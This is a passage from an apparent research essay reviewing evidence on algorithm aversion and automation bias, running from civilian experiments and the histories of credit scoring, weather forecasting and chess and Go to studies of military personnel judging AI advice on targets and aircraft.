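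Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, predicting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. The model missed by about 80 bicycles on average. Of the participants who could not change its predictions, 51% chose it, compared with 74% of those who could change them by up to 50, which is close to the original result. This time, free adjustment did not clearly reduce accuracy. People who could change the model's predictions as they liked missed by 100 bicycles, and people offered limited changes missed by 110, a difference that could be due to chance. But everyone in the first group saw the model's predictions, while a quarter of the second group had turned the model down and guessed alone.

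In a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, letting people monitor and change an algorithm's recommendations raised its uptake by 7 percentage points, but their changes made the final decisions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. This is the clearest sign that letting people adjust an algorithm makes them rely on it more without helping them judge when they should.

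All of these participants were students or online workers. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves wrote that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative.

### Showing how the model works

In the same experiment, Bohlen and colleagues tested the common assumption that experts reject algorithms because they can't see how they work. They gave half of their 280 participants six graphs, which were enough to show exactly how the model worked because it added up separate effects for temperature, wind, humidity, weather, time of day and type of day.

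Seeing the graphs made little difference. Among those who had to choose, 64% of the people who had seen the graphs picked the model, compared with 60% of the people who had not. People who had seen the graphs also made better predictions, by 7 bicycles on average, but both differences could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of the size they observed. They also showed the graphs only once, before the task, and did not check whether anybody had studied them.

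Transparency can even make errors harder to notice. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings understood it better, but they did not follow it more when doing so would have helped. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much to look at, and so relied more on its wrong answers.

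### Feedback and training

Unlike the other remedies, feedback can in principle lead people both to trust a good algorithm and to abandon a bad one, if they see enough outcomes.

In a 2021 experiment by Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues, participants spent 40 rounds forecasting whether a share price would rise or fall. In each round, they could make the forecast themselves or leave it to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. People who relied on intuition were right slightly more than half the time. Participants learned the outcome after each round, and they gradually became less likely to avoid the algorithm.

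This looks like the reverse of the airline experiment, in which people who had watched a model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. One difference is the number of rounds. If one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another guesses at random, the guesser will do at least as well about 24% of the time over ten rounds, but only about 4% of the time over 40. In a short trial, everyone sees the algorithm make mistakes, but it takes a longer one for nearly everyone to see that it makes fewer than they do. Answers in the share-price task were also either right or wrong, so participants could not console themselves that they had come close.

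People's reliance on an algorithm also depends on whether they believe it can improve. In an online experiment that Benedikt Berger and colleagues published in 2021, people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but relied less on the algorithm once they were familiar with it and had seen it err. Showing people that the algorithm could learn cancelled out this loss. This fits the earlier finding that people think models are poor at learning from mistakes. Whether the remedy leads to correct reliance depends on whether the algorithm does improve, and a supplier could easily make an algorithm seem to improve when it doesn't.

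The jury experiments of Sieck and Arkes give some support to training that targets people's confidence in their own judgment. Strong feedback on overconfidence led people to use an equation more and judge better. Other training targets the opposite problem, relying too much on a program. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the program fail a few times during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

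Showing people an algorithm's mistakes can therefore make them more careful or make them give up on it. The plant operators kept using the program and could verify each diagnosis against the plant's readings. The people in the airline experiment could not check a forecast before the outcome was known, so they could respond to the errors only by trusting the model less overall. Error training probably helps people judge when to rely on an algorithm only if they can check its answers independently.

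### Systems that withhold advice

A program can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would be right in 80 of 100 cases, and it can identify 20 in which it is right only half the time. If it does not answer those 20, it is right in 70 of the remaining 80, so the accuracy of its answers rises from 80% to 87.5%. Users who follow it as often as before will follow less bad advice, but they will have to handle the 20 hardest cases alone.

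Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether an AI that sometimes gives no advice also changes how people treat the advice they do get. Their 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they chose an option, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice, except that some participants got no advice on two of the decisions. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

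The effect depended on how much people thought they knew. Among the 115 who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance rose from 38% to 53% when the AI had sometimes given no advice. Among the others, it fell from 73% to 68%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI advised on everything, the confident group became less receptive during the session, even though the advice was always sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing a recommendation with one's own view, which resembles what happens to physicians who receive too many drug alerts.

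This is one of the few remedies that worked best on the people most inclined to refuse, but the experiment did not test its main benefit, because the AI's silence did not depend on how sure it was. The researchers picked the silent decisions at random, after telling participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful. The advice was never wrong, so the experiment does not show whether the confident group would also have accepted bad recommendations more readily. Every decision had two equally good options, and participants who had already picked one saw a recommendation for the other, so some of the acceptance did not improve decisions. A further analysis suggests that acceptance also rose where the advice would have helped, but the researchers call this evidence exploratory. The confident participants were not necessarily experts, since they had only rated themselves.

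### Recruit interviews in the Israeli army

The best-known case of soldiers accepting a formula comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In 1955, as a 21-year-old lieutenant with a bachelor's degree, he had to design an interview for the whole Israeli army. Under the system he inherited, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, young conscripts with a few weeks' training talked to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and formed a general impression of how well he would do. Follow-up studies had already shown that these impressions predicted almost nothing.

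Kahneman had just read Meehl's book. He chose six traits, including responsibility, sociability and what he called "masculine pride", and wrote factual questions for each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how often he saw friends. Interviewers had to score one trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next, so that a good first impression would not affect the later scores. A formula would then combine the scores without further input from the interviewer.

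The interviewers nearly mutinied, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. Kahneman offered a compromise. They would conduct the interview exactly as instructed, but could then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give him a final score from 1 to 5.

A few months and several hundred interviews later, the recruits' commanding officers evaluated them. The sum of the six scores predicted those evaluations much better than the old impressions had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum, and he gave the two equal weight in the formula. He told the same story in *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, an Alliance for Decision Education podcast interview, and added that the intuitive score contained information that the six ratings did not.

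That last point is what justifies including it. If two scores predict an outcome equally well, each with correlation *r*, and correlate *c* with each other, their average predicts it with correlation

*r* × √(2 / (1 + *c*))

With *r* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.5, the average reaches 0.35. If the intuitive score repeated the other six, *c* would be 1 and the army would have gained only the interviewers' cooperation from it.

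The compromise and the adjustable forecast both gave people a say, but in different ways. Dietvorst's participants changed the model's answer after seeing it. The interviewers supplied one more input, which the formula weighted the same for every recruit, so no interviewer could overrule the result. Kahneman opposes letting anyone overrule the formula. He advises someone hiring a sales representative to use the six scores but forbids the closed-eyes rating, because that person also makes the final decision and would be tempted to invent broken-leg exceptions.

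Kahneman was less strict with executives. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which he wrote with Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposes that a board rate each aspect of a proposed acquisition separately before discussing the whole. It advises against fixed weights, partly because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition. This concession may be necessary to get the method adopted, but it removes the formula, so the Israeli results provide little evidence of how well the boardroom version works.

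Kahneman visited his old base some 45 years later and found the army's interview little changed, including the instruction to close one's eyes. In the podcast, he said he believed it was still in use after 68 years. The evidence from the 1950s is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Kahneman told the story from memory decades later and gave no correlations, describing the improvement only as one from "completely useless" to "moderately useful". Accounts also differ on the date, with Lovallo placing the interview in 1956. The old and new methods were used on different recruits, and success was measured by the opinions of commanding officers.

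The people who gave way were conscripts, not experienced experts protecting a career, and Kahneman had the authority to tell them what to do. Their task was to select personnel, a kind of prediction at which formulas have done well since the 1940s. The commanding officers supplied the scores used to test the formula, but nobody asked them to follow a formula themselves.

### Credit scoring

Loan officers once interviewed applicants and judged their character to decide whether to lend. The economist David Durand showed in 1941 that a simple points system could separate good loans from bad ones. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company to sell such systems. In 1958 they wrote to the 50 largest American lenders offering to explain the idea, and one replied.

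Credit scoring spread in the late 1960s because credit cards brought in more applications than lenders had the money or staff to judge individually, according to Lyn Thomas's 2000 survey of the field. Thomas reports that lenders who adopted scoring found it also predicted better, and their default rates fell by half or more. Federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 then helped by giving statistically sound scoring systems a recognised status, at a time when a loan officer's personal impressions could expose a bank to charges of discrimination. Fair and Isaac's company introduced a general score based on credit-bureau records in 1989, and the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies endorsed its use in 1995. Scoring took nearly 40 years to go from the first letter to general use in mortgages.

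Few loan officers seem to have been persuaded. Their employers took the decision away from them, and in 2011 Kahneman remarked that people took it for granted that credit limits were set without human judgement. Human lenders kept more of their role in large business loans, where there are fewer similar cases and more to learn from talking to the borrower.

Competition made it expensive for lenders to refuse credit scoring. Suppose half of all applicants default at a rate of 2% and the other half at 10%. Lenders who can't tell them apart will set their prices for a default rate of 6%. If one lender starts using a score that separates the two groups, it can win the safer applicants by offering them a lower price. Its rivals are left with customers who default at 10% but pay a price meant for 6%, so they lose money even though their judgement is no worse than before. Hospitals don't face this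 particular pressure, because a physician who ignores a good formula doesn't end up with sicker patients as a result.

Capital One's founders, the consultants Richard Fairbank and Nigel Morris, wanted to use data and continual testing to decide which credit card to offer each customer. Many banks turned them down before Signet, a regional bank in Virginia, hired them in 1988. The card business grew so quickly that Signet made it a separate company in 1994, and other card issuers adopted similar methods.

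There is also good evidence that automated scoring improved decisions at one firm. Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin studied a large car-finance company that adopted it, and estimated in 2013 that it raised profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. It also made profits differ less between dealerships, which suggests that the score replaced local judgement of very uneven quality.

Lenders can check their decisions because every loan is eventually repaid or not. They have no such record for applicants they reject, so some lenders have deliberately accepted a few below the cut-off to see whether they repay. A parole board could hardly release high-risk prisoners for the same purpose.

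### Weather forecasting

American government weather forecasters began receiving routine computer forecasts in 1955, and they kept their jobs. The first computer forecasts were poor, and forecasters who preferred their own charts were right to do so. The computer's charts of the upper atmosphere became useful within a few years, but a person still had to turn them into a forecast of the next day's temperature in a particular town. In 1972 Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry described a statistical method for that step, using regression to relate the computer's past output to the weather that local stations then recorded.

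Forecasters came to start from this guidance and change it where they saw reason to. They could find out the next day whether the change had helped. Their profession had long scored its forecasts. In 1950, Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score for checking forecasts like "70% chance of rain", and psychologists now use it to grade experts. Researchers later found that it rained on close to 70% of the days with that forecast.

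How much the forecasters' changes add is less certain. According to the weather service's own figures, which Nate Silver cites in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, people improved the computer's precipitation forecasts by about 25% and its temperature forecasts by about 10%. But in 2005 Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass found that the average output of several statistical systems matched or beat the official forecasts overall at 29 American stations. The forecasters did relatively better over short periods and in unusual weather, the conditions in which one would expect to find broken legs.

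The change came mainly from the weather service's own scores. Competition had little to do with it, because the service was a public body with no rival that could take its customers. The same habit of scoring helped when machine learning arrived, because everyone had already agreed on how to tell which forecast was better. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its GraphCast model had beaten the leading physics-based system on about 90% of the measures tested. In February 2025, the European forecasting centre that ran that system put its own machine-learning model into daily operation.

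### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Kasparov did not concede that the machine was better and suspected that people had intervened. Professional chess players had already been using databases and chess programs to prepare for games for several years, and as the programs improved, no serious professional could do without them. Players who prepared without a strong program risked facing an opponent who had used one to find a refutation of their opening.

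Go changed faster. Before his match with DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. Over the next two years, programs of similar strength became freely available, and professionals began to train with them and copy their moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, as players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals made fewer and smaller mistakes after the first of these freely available programs came out, and that younger players improved more than older ones.

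The players were persuaded, and the rules protected them from being replaced by banning the use of programs during games. The public also still pays to watch people. The example is of limited use because a player never has to decide during a game whether to overrule the program. He studies its answers beforehand and plays from memory and judgement. Using the program only for study may also explain why these professionals became better at working alone, while the Polish colonoscopists, who used their program on the job, seem to have become worse.

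Go programs also give players feedback that few other experts can get. A player can use a program to see how much each of his moves changed his chance of winning, so he finds out which decisions were bad even in a game he won, whereas a forecaster or a lender learns only how a case turned out.

Lee retired in 2019 and said that AI was an entity that could not be defeated. Professionals accepted the machines' superiority within about three years, though not all were glad to.

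### Scoring, competition and the cases nobody remembers

The four civilian histories differ in most respects other than scoring.

| Field | Period of change | What happened to the experts | How soon outcomes were known | Pressure from competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 1958 to the mid-1990s | Mostly bypassed | Months or years, for approved loans only | Strong |
| Weather | 1955 to the 1970s | Kept, working from the computer's output | Usually within days | Weak |
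| Chess | 1990s and 2000s | Persuaded, but play unaided | At the end of each game | Strong |
| Go | 2016 to about 2019 | Persuaded, but play unaided | At the end of each game | Strong |

In each field, somebody kept a record of results that the experts could not easily dispute. Competition seems to have sped up the decline in refusal and punished those who held out, but refusal declined at the weather service without it. The experts did not always have to be persuaded, since the lenders' managers could act on the results without their agreement.

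Clinical psychology is an example of a field where neither condition holds. *Memories of a summer with David Rapaport in 1960, and possible sequelae* (Kahneman, 2019) records a meeting of psychoanalysts at which Kahneman said that history had proved Meehl right. The psychologist Morris Eagle replied that he doubted many people in the room accepted this, 65 years after Meehl's book. Kahneman thought the reason was that therapists constantly anticipate what a patient will say or do next in a session, and are often right. This makes them confident in their predictions about the patient's life years later, which hardly anyone checks. A former student recalled at the same meeting that Meehl did check. He kept a notebook of the patients he referred to other therapists, followed them up after a year, and stopped sending a given kind of patient to therapists who had failed with that kind.

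But good records do not guarantee adoption. Dozens of studies have found structured interviews more accurate than free conversation, but according to Lovallo many recruiters still resist them. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford, chose treatments for ten patients with meningitis, as did Stanford's own physicians. In 1979 outside specialists compared the choices and found 65% of the program's acceptable, and no more than 62.5% of any faculty member's. Hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use.

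Failures like these are much harder to find than successes. Credit scores are well known, but a bank that tried a points system in 1960 and dropped it probably left no record. A search for algorithms that experts came to accept will turn up cases with scoring and competition, but there may be just as many cases with both in which experts kept rejecting the algorithm. The task itself may also explain the link. Fields in which outcomes arrive quickly and often supply plenty of data for building an algorithm, so the algorithm is more likely to be good, and experts may accept it for that reason. Separating these explanations would require a list that added each algorithm when it was first shown to beat the experts, whatever happened to it later, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

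## Studies of military personnel using algorithmic advice

Since 2023, researchers have run a few experiments to see whether soldiers, cadets and senior officers respond to algorithms the way civilian experts do. Some participants trusted information less when it came from a machine than when it came from a person, and others seemed to ignore the machine. But the published accounts do not describe any algorithm that had proved more accurate than the participants, so it is hard to say whether rejecting the advice was a mistake.

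### Cadets who identified aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, the cadet then saw a verdict from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the verdict was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested.

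In May 2025, 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
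|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The paper counts a switch to wrong AI advice as automation bias and a failure to switch to correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. By these definitions, cadets showed automation bias less than half as often as civilians did, but showed algorithm aversion just as often.

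The figures for aversion are doubtful because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start. The cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which comes to roughly 520 trials, almost exactly the published total. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who recognised an aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would therefore count as rejecting correct advice.

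Such agreements probably make up much of the 44.4%. The AI was right in about half of the trials, and a cadet could reject its correct advice only after giving a wrong answer. A cadet who guessed every time would first answer wrongly in about half of those trials, so genuine rejections could hardly exceed 25% of all trials. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, the limit would be about 12%. The two groups may have had nearly the same rate mainly because the AI was right equally often for both.

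Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. The cadets had some grounds for confidence, since their accuracy in practice was 77%. At that rate, a cadet who never changed an answer would have done much better than one who always followed the AI, which was right half the time. The cadets could not have known this, because they had only the description of the AI's testing to judge it by.

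The finding about wrong advice is more secure, although the 3.9% and 9.0% are based on all trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this error. When the researchers considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and other factors, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%.

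Some of that gap may reflect differences in skill at the task. The civilians scored 52% on the practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five aircraft are too few to measure skill precisely.

The cadets may also have been more careful because they were surveyed three years after the civilians. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the cadets had had more than two years to see chatbots make confident mistakes. Young civilians tested in 2025 might have been just as careful. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The groups also differed in nationality and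 sex, with women making up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians.

The experiment did not test any training, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents it as if it did. West Point both selects its cadets and teaches them about AI, and nobody assigned similar people to attend or not attend, so the experiment can't separate the effects of selection and teaching. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

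Cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI and the human analyst, and Logg's national security professionals also showed no clear preference between human and algorithmic advice. But the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That was a sensible response to the description, even though the "tested" advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others.

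### Israeli personnel who approved strikes

The largest military study found that participants preferred human sources. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close copy of a decision support system that a military had used for targeting. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

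*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes a project to test the common fear that people will defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient. Shereshevsky summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

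The article's abstract calls this algorithmic aversion. However, neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any reason for participants to think the system was more accurate than the officers. Without such a reason, an officer who prefers a familiar human source to an unfamiliar program is being cautious, and may well be right. The study is closer to Logg's experiments with two labels than to Dietvorst's, in which the model was more accurate. But Logg's human advisers were usually amateurs, while the Israeli participants compared the system with professional intelligence officers.

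A small difference in trust could explain the larger gap at high collateral damage, again without any special dislike of machines. Suppose an officer thinks that human intelligence identifies a target correctly 90% of the time and the program 85%. For a strike with few civilians nearby, he wants to be at least 80% sure, so he approves it on either source. With many civilians nearby, he wants to be 88% sure, so he approves it only on human intelligence. His opinion of the program is the same in both cases, but the difference in trust changes his decision only in the second.

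The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, the second experiment showed them three pieces of source data for each strike. This data presumably helped the officers assess the specific target, whereas the graphs in the bicycle-rental experiment explained only how a model worked in general. Equal approval rates do not show that the officers made better decisions, because convincing details could lead them to approve bad targets as well as good ones. Testing for that would require strikes with known right answers.

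### Reports of rapid approvals in Gaza

Press reports about the war in Gaza describe almost the opposite behaviour. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises an investigation by *+972 Magazine*, which found that an AI system had selected more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input and that personnel had ignored its 10% false positive rate. A reader on Schneier on Security pointed out that *Black Box Warfare* itself cites reports of operators taking as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants.

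Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think early reports that operators had only seconds to make these decisions were probably wrong. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had chosen to accept.

Even if the reports of rapid approval are accurate, they are compatible with the experiments. The experiments compared how people responded to two sources, while the press reports concern how closely people checked one of them. If officers approved 95% of strikes based on human intelligence and 90% of those based on a program, an experiment would find a preference for people, but an observer would see officers approving nearly everything the program suggested. Participants in an experiment may also take more care than they would partway through a long list of targets, because they know someone is studying their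 decisions.

Rapid approval is not always automation bias, because the operator may have had no way to spot the mistake. If one in ten of 30,000 targets was a mistake, the system misidentified about 3,000 people. An operator who approved one of them relied on the system too much if he had a file that could have exposed the mistake and time to read it. If the file contained nothing that could have exposed it, or his orders allowed him only 20 seconds, the error came from whoever designed the process and accepted the one-in-ten error rate.

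Some leaders may not have known that they were relying on an algorithm. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports for senior leaders did not show how analysts or systems had derived the information. Even a commander who distrusts algorithms cannot give their conclusions less weight than a person's if the report does not show which conclusions are theirs.

### Trainee officers who saw labelled video

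Participants in an Australian study seemed to take no notice of the AI, whereas people in the Israeli experiments responded to the source of the information. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely operated weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, possibly carrying a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The trainee had to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent and spare everyone else.

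Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those that object-recognition software adds to a picture, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, but the object the stranger was carrying made a large difference. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper clips of one series, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% when he had a camera. Trainees evidently shot many people who were holding cameras, so correct labels could have improved many decisions.

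As in the West Point experiment, the trainees still had good reason to ignore the AI. The researchers had warned them that its labels could be wrong, and half of the labels were. The study therefore cannot show how trainees would treat software that was right 95% of the time. With only 81 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable trusting their own eyes, which would fit the civilian finding that people are least likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement.

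### Senior officers' stated trust

Cadets and trainees have little command experience. The participants most similar to senior commanders were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed them in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from officers like them. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports a sample of nearly 100 and notes that it does not represent the military as a whole.

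Officers each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, effect on casualties and legal oversight. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision and 0.70 for the highest precision. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

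Civilian casualties affected trust the most. Trust was about 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest (two or fewer). The system's precision had a smaller effect, partly because the descriptions varied casualties over a much wider range. An officer can judge a system's accuracy correctly and still distrust it because of the deaths it causes.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis. But the survey described technology that an army used for tasks such as strikes, gathering intelligence or relaying communications. Officers received no recommendation about whether to escalate or negotiate that they could accept or reject, so the survey measured their trust in the technology, not their reliance on it.

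In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Experience may make officers more sceptical, as it seems to make radiologists, but the cadets and senior officers also belonged to different generations.

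### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show the danger of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

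The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts that account. In it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis's sensor data were accurate but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. People still had to judge that. The crew could not have rejected a correct identification, because the system was not designed to make one.

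The ship received Flight 655's civilian identification signal, which correctly pointed to an airliner. An operator also picked up a military signal and attributed it to the same aircraft. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical branch, writes in *The Fog of War* that the military signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The civilian signal did not settle the question, because the crew knew that Iranian military aircraft could send both kinds of signal.

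The other important fact was whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found the airliner was climbing, although Crowe had at first announced that it was diving. A crew member had told the captain that it was descending, and the inquiry could not satisfactorily explain the mistake.

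Cox attributes the crew's mistaken belief that Flight 655 was descending to a mix-up over track numbers. The computer had given Flight 655 a new number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet that was descending elsewhere. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the American jet instead of Flight 655. A paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Vicennes incident*, treats this as only one possible explanation. If it is correct, the crew misunderstood which aircraft the computer was describing, partly because of the renumbering, rather than distrusting the computer.

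The conduct of David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, was closer to over-reliance. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and not emitting the radar signals he would expect from an F-14, and concluded that it was an airliner. In Cox's account, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*'s more advanced radar gave its crew better information than he had.

The case is therefore poor evidence that officers reject correct advice from machines, but it shows how little time they may have to check that advice. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the possible threat, and the inquiry found that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision to fire. Crowe doubted that correcting the reported altitude would have changed that decision.

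### Conditions that nobody has tested

None of these experiments observed senior commanders using an algorithm's advice. The war college officers were the closest in rank, but they only rated descriptions. Every decision participants made concerned an aircraft, a stranger on a screen or a proposed strike. None of the experiments tested an operational decision, such as where to commit a reserve, or a strategic one, such as how to respond to an enemy's mobilisation.

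The stakes for participants were also low. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark for completing the survey, and no decision in any of the experiments could kill a real person. Higher stakes might make officers check advice more carefully, or might leave them too busy and frightened to check it.

None of the studies reports letting participants see how an algorithm performed over a long series of decisions. So they cannot show whether soldiers lose confidence in a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, as people did in the airline experiment, or come to rely on it after 40 rounds, as people did when forecasting share prices. The *Vincennes* incident is a single event, and the press reports from Gaza do not compare individual approvals with what the operators could have known.

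Training exercises could fill part of this gap for target identification, since the organisers know where the opposing force is and which vehicles are decoys. The organisers could record an officer's first judgement, show him the algorithm's advice and score both against the truth over several hundred decisions.

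## How command decisions differ from the decisions studied

No published experiment has given a senior commander a proven algorithm, so applying the civilian findings to command requires comparing the tasks studied with the tasks commanders face. Recht's proof that a formula can match any expert with the same data holds only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, performance is scored by averages, and the future resembles the past. The table shows how far three command tasks meet the first three conditions.

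| Task | Few possible outcomes | Machine-readable data | Scoring by averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a target | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds if someone later establishes the truth |
| Choosing a course of action | Fails | Partly holds | Mostly fails |
| Judging whether a rival will escalate | Holds if the question is precise | Partly holds | Weak, because crises are few |

### Targets, plans and intentions

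Of the decisions commanders make, target identification most resembles the decisions studied. A vehicle either is or isn't a missile launcher, a camera can supply numerical data about it, and an air force may see thousands of vehicles in one campaign. Scoring the decisions is harder, because someone has to find out afterwards what each vehicle was and decide how to weigh killing a lorry driver by mistake against letting a launcher escape.

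A program's flags can also become much less reliable when the mix of vehicles changes, even if it recognises each kind as well as before. Suppose it labels 95% of launchers and 95% of lorries correctly. In a test where half the vehicles are launchers, 95% of those it flags as launchers are launchers. On a road where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, it would flag 95 of the 100 launchers in every 10,000 vehicles, but also 495 of the 9,900 lorries, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. An officer on that road would have good reason to doubt most of them, although the program's advertised accuracy has not changed. Its designers could correct for this only if they knew roughly how rare launchers were.

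Choosing a course of action is the command decision least like those studied. Even with only two roads on the map, a commander can also wait, divide his force, or feint along one and attack along the other. Meehl left open-ended questions like this to clinicians. The commander also learns only how his chosen plan turned out, and a poor plan can succeed by luck. His staff could still separate out narrower questions, such as how many hours a column will take to reach a bridge, and a formula might well answer those better than an experienced officer.

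Forecasters can turn a worry about escalation into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rival's troops will cross the border before 1 June. But the answer depends partly on how people respond to the forecast. If the government reinforces the border after a warning, the rival may call off a planned attack, and the warning will look like a false alarm. If the rival had no plan to attack, the reinforcements may frighten it into attacking, and the mistaken warning would come true.

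AI that reads text and images makes the condition about data easier to meet for all three tasks. A language model can read patrol reports, intercepted messages and speeches that a clerk would once have had to code by hand, much as GPT-5 read the parole transcripts. But it does not supply the missing outcomes, and an enemy may have written some of the material to mislead it.

### When intuition deserves trust

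A weaker case for the formula does not make the commander's own judgement any better. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions worked.

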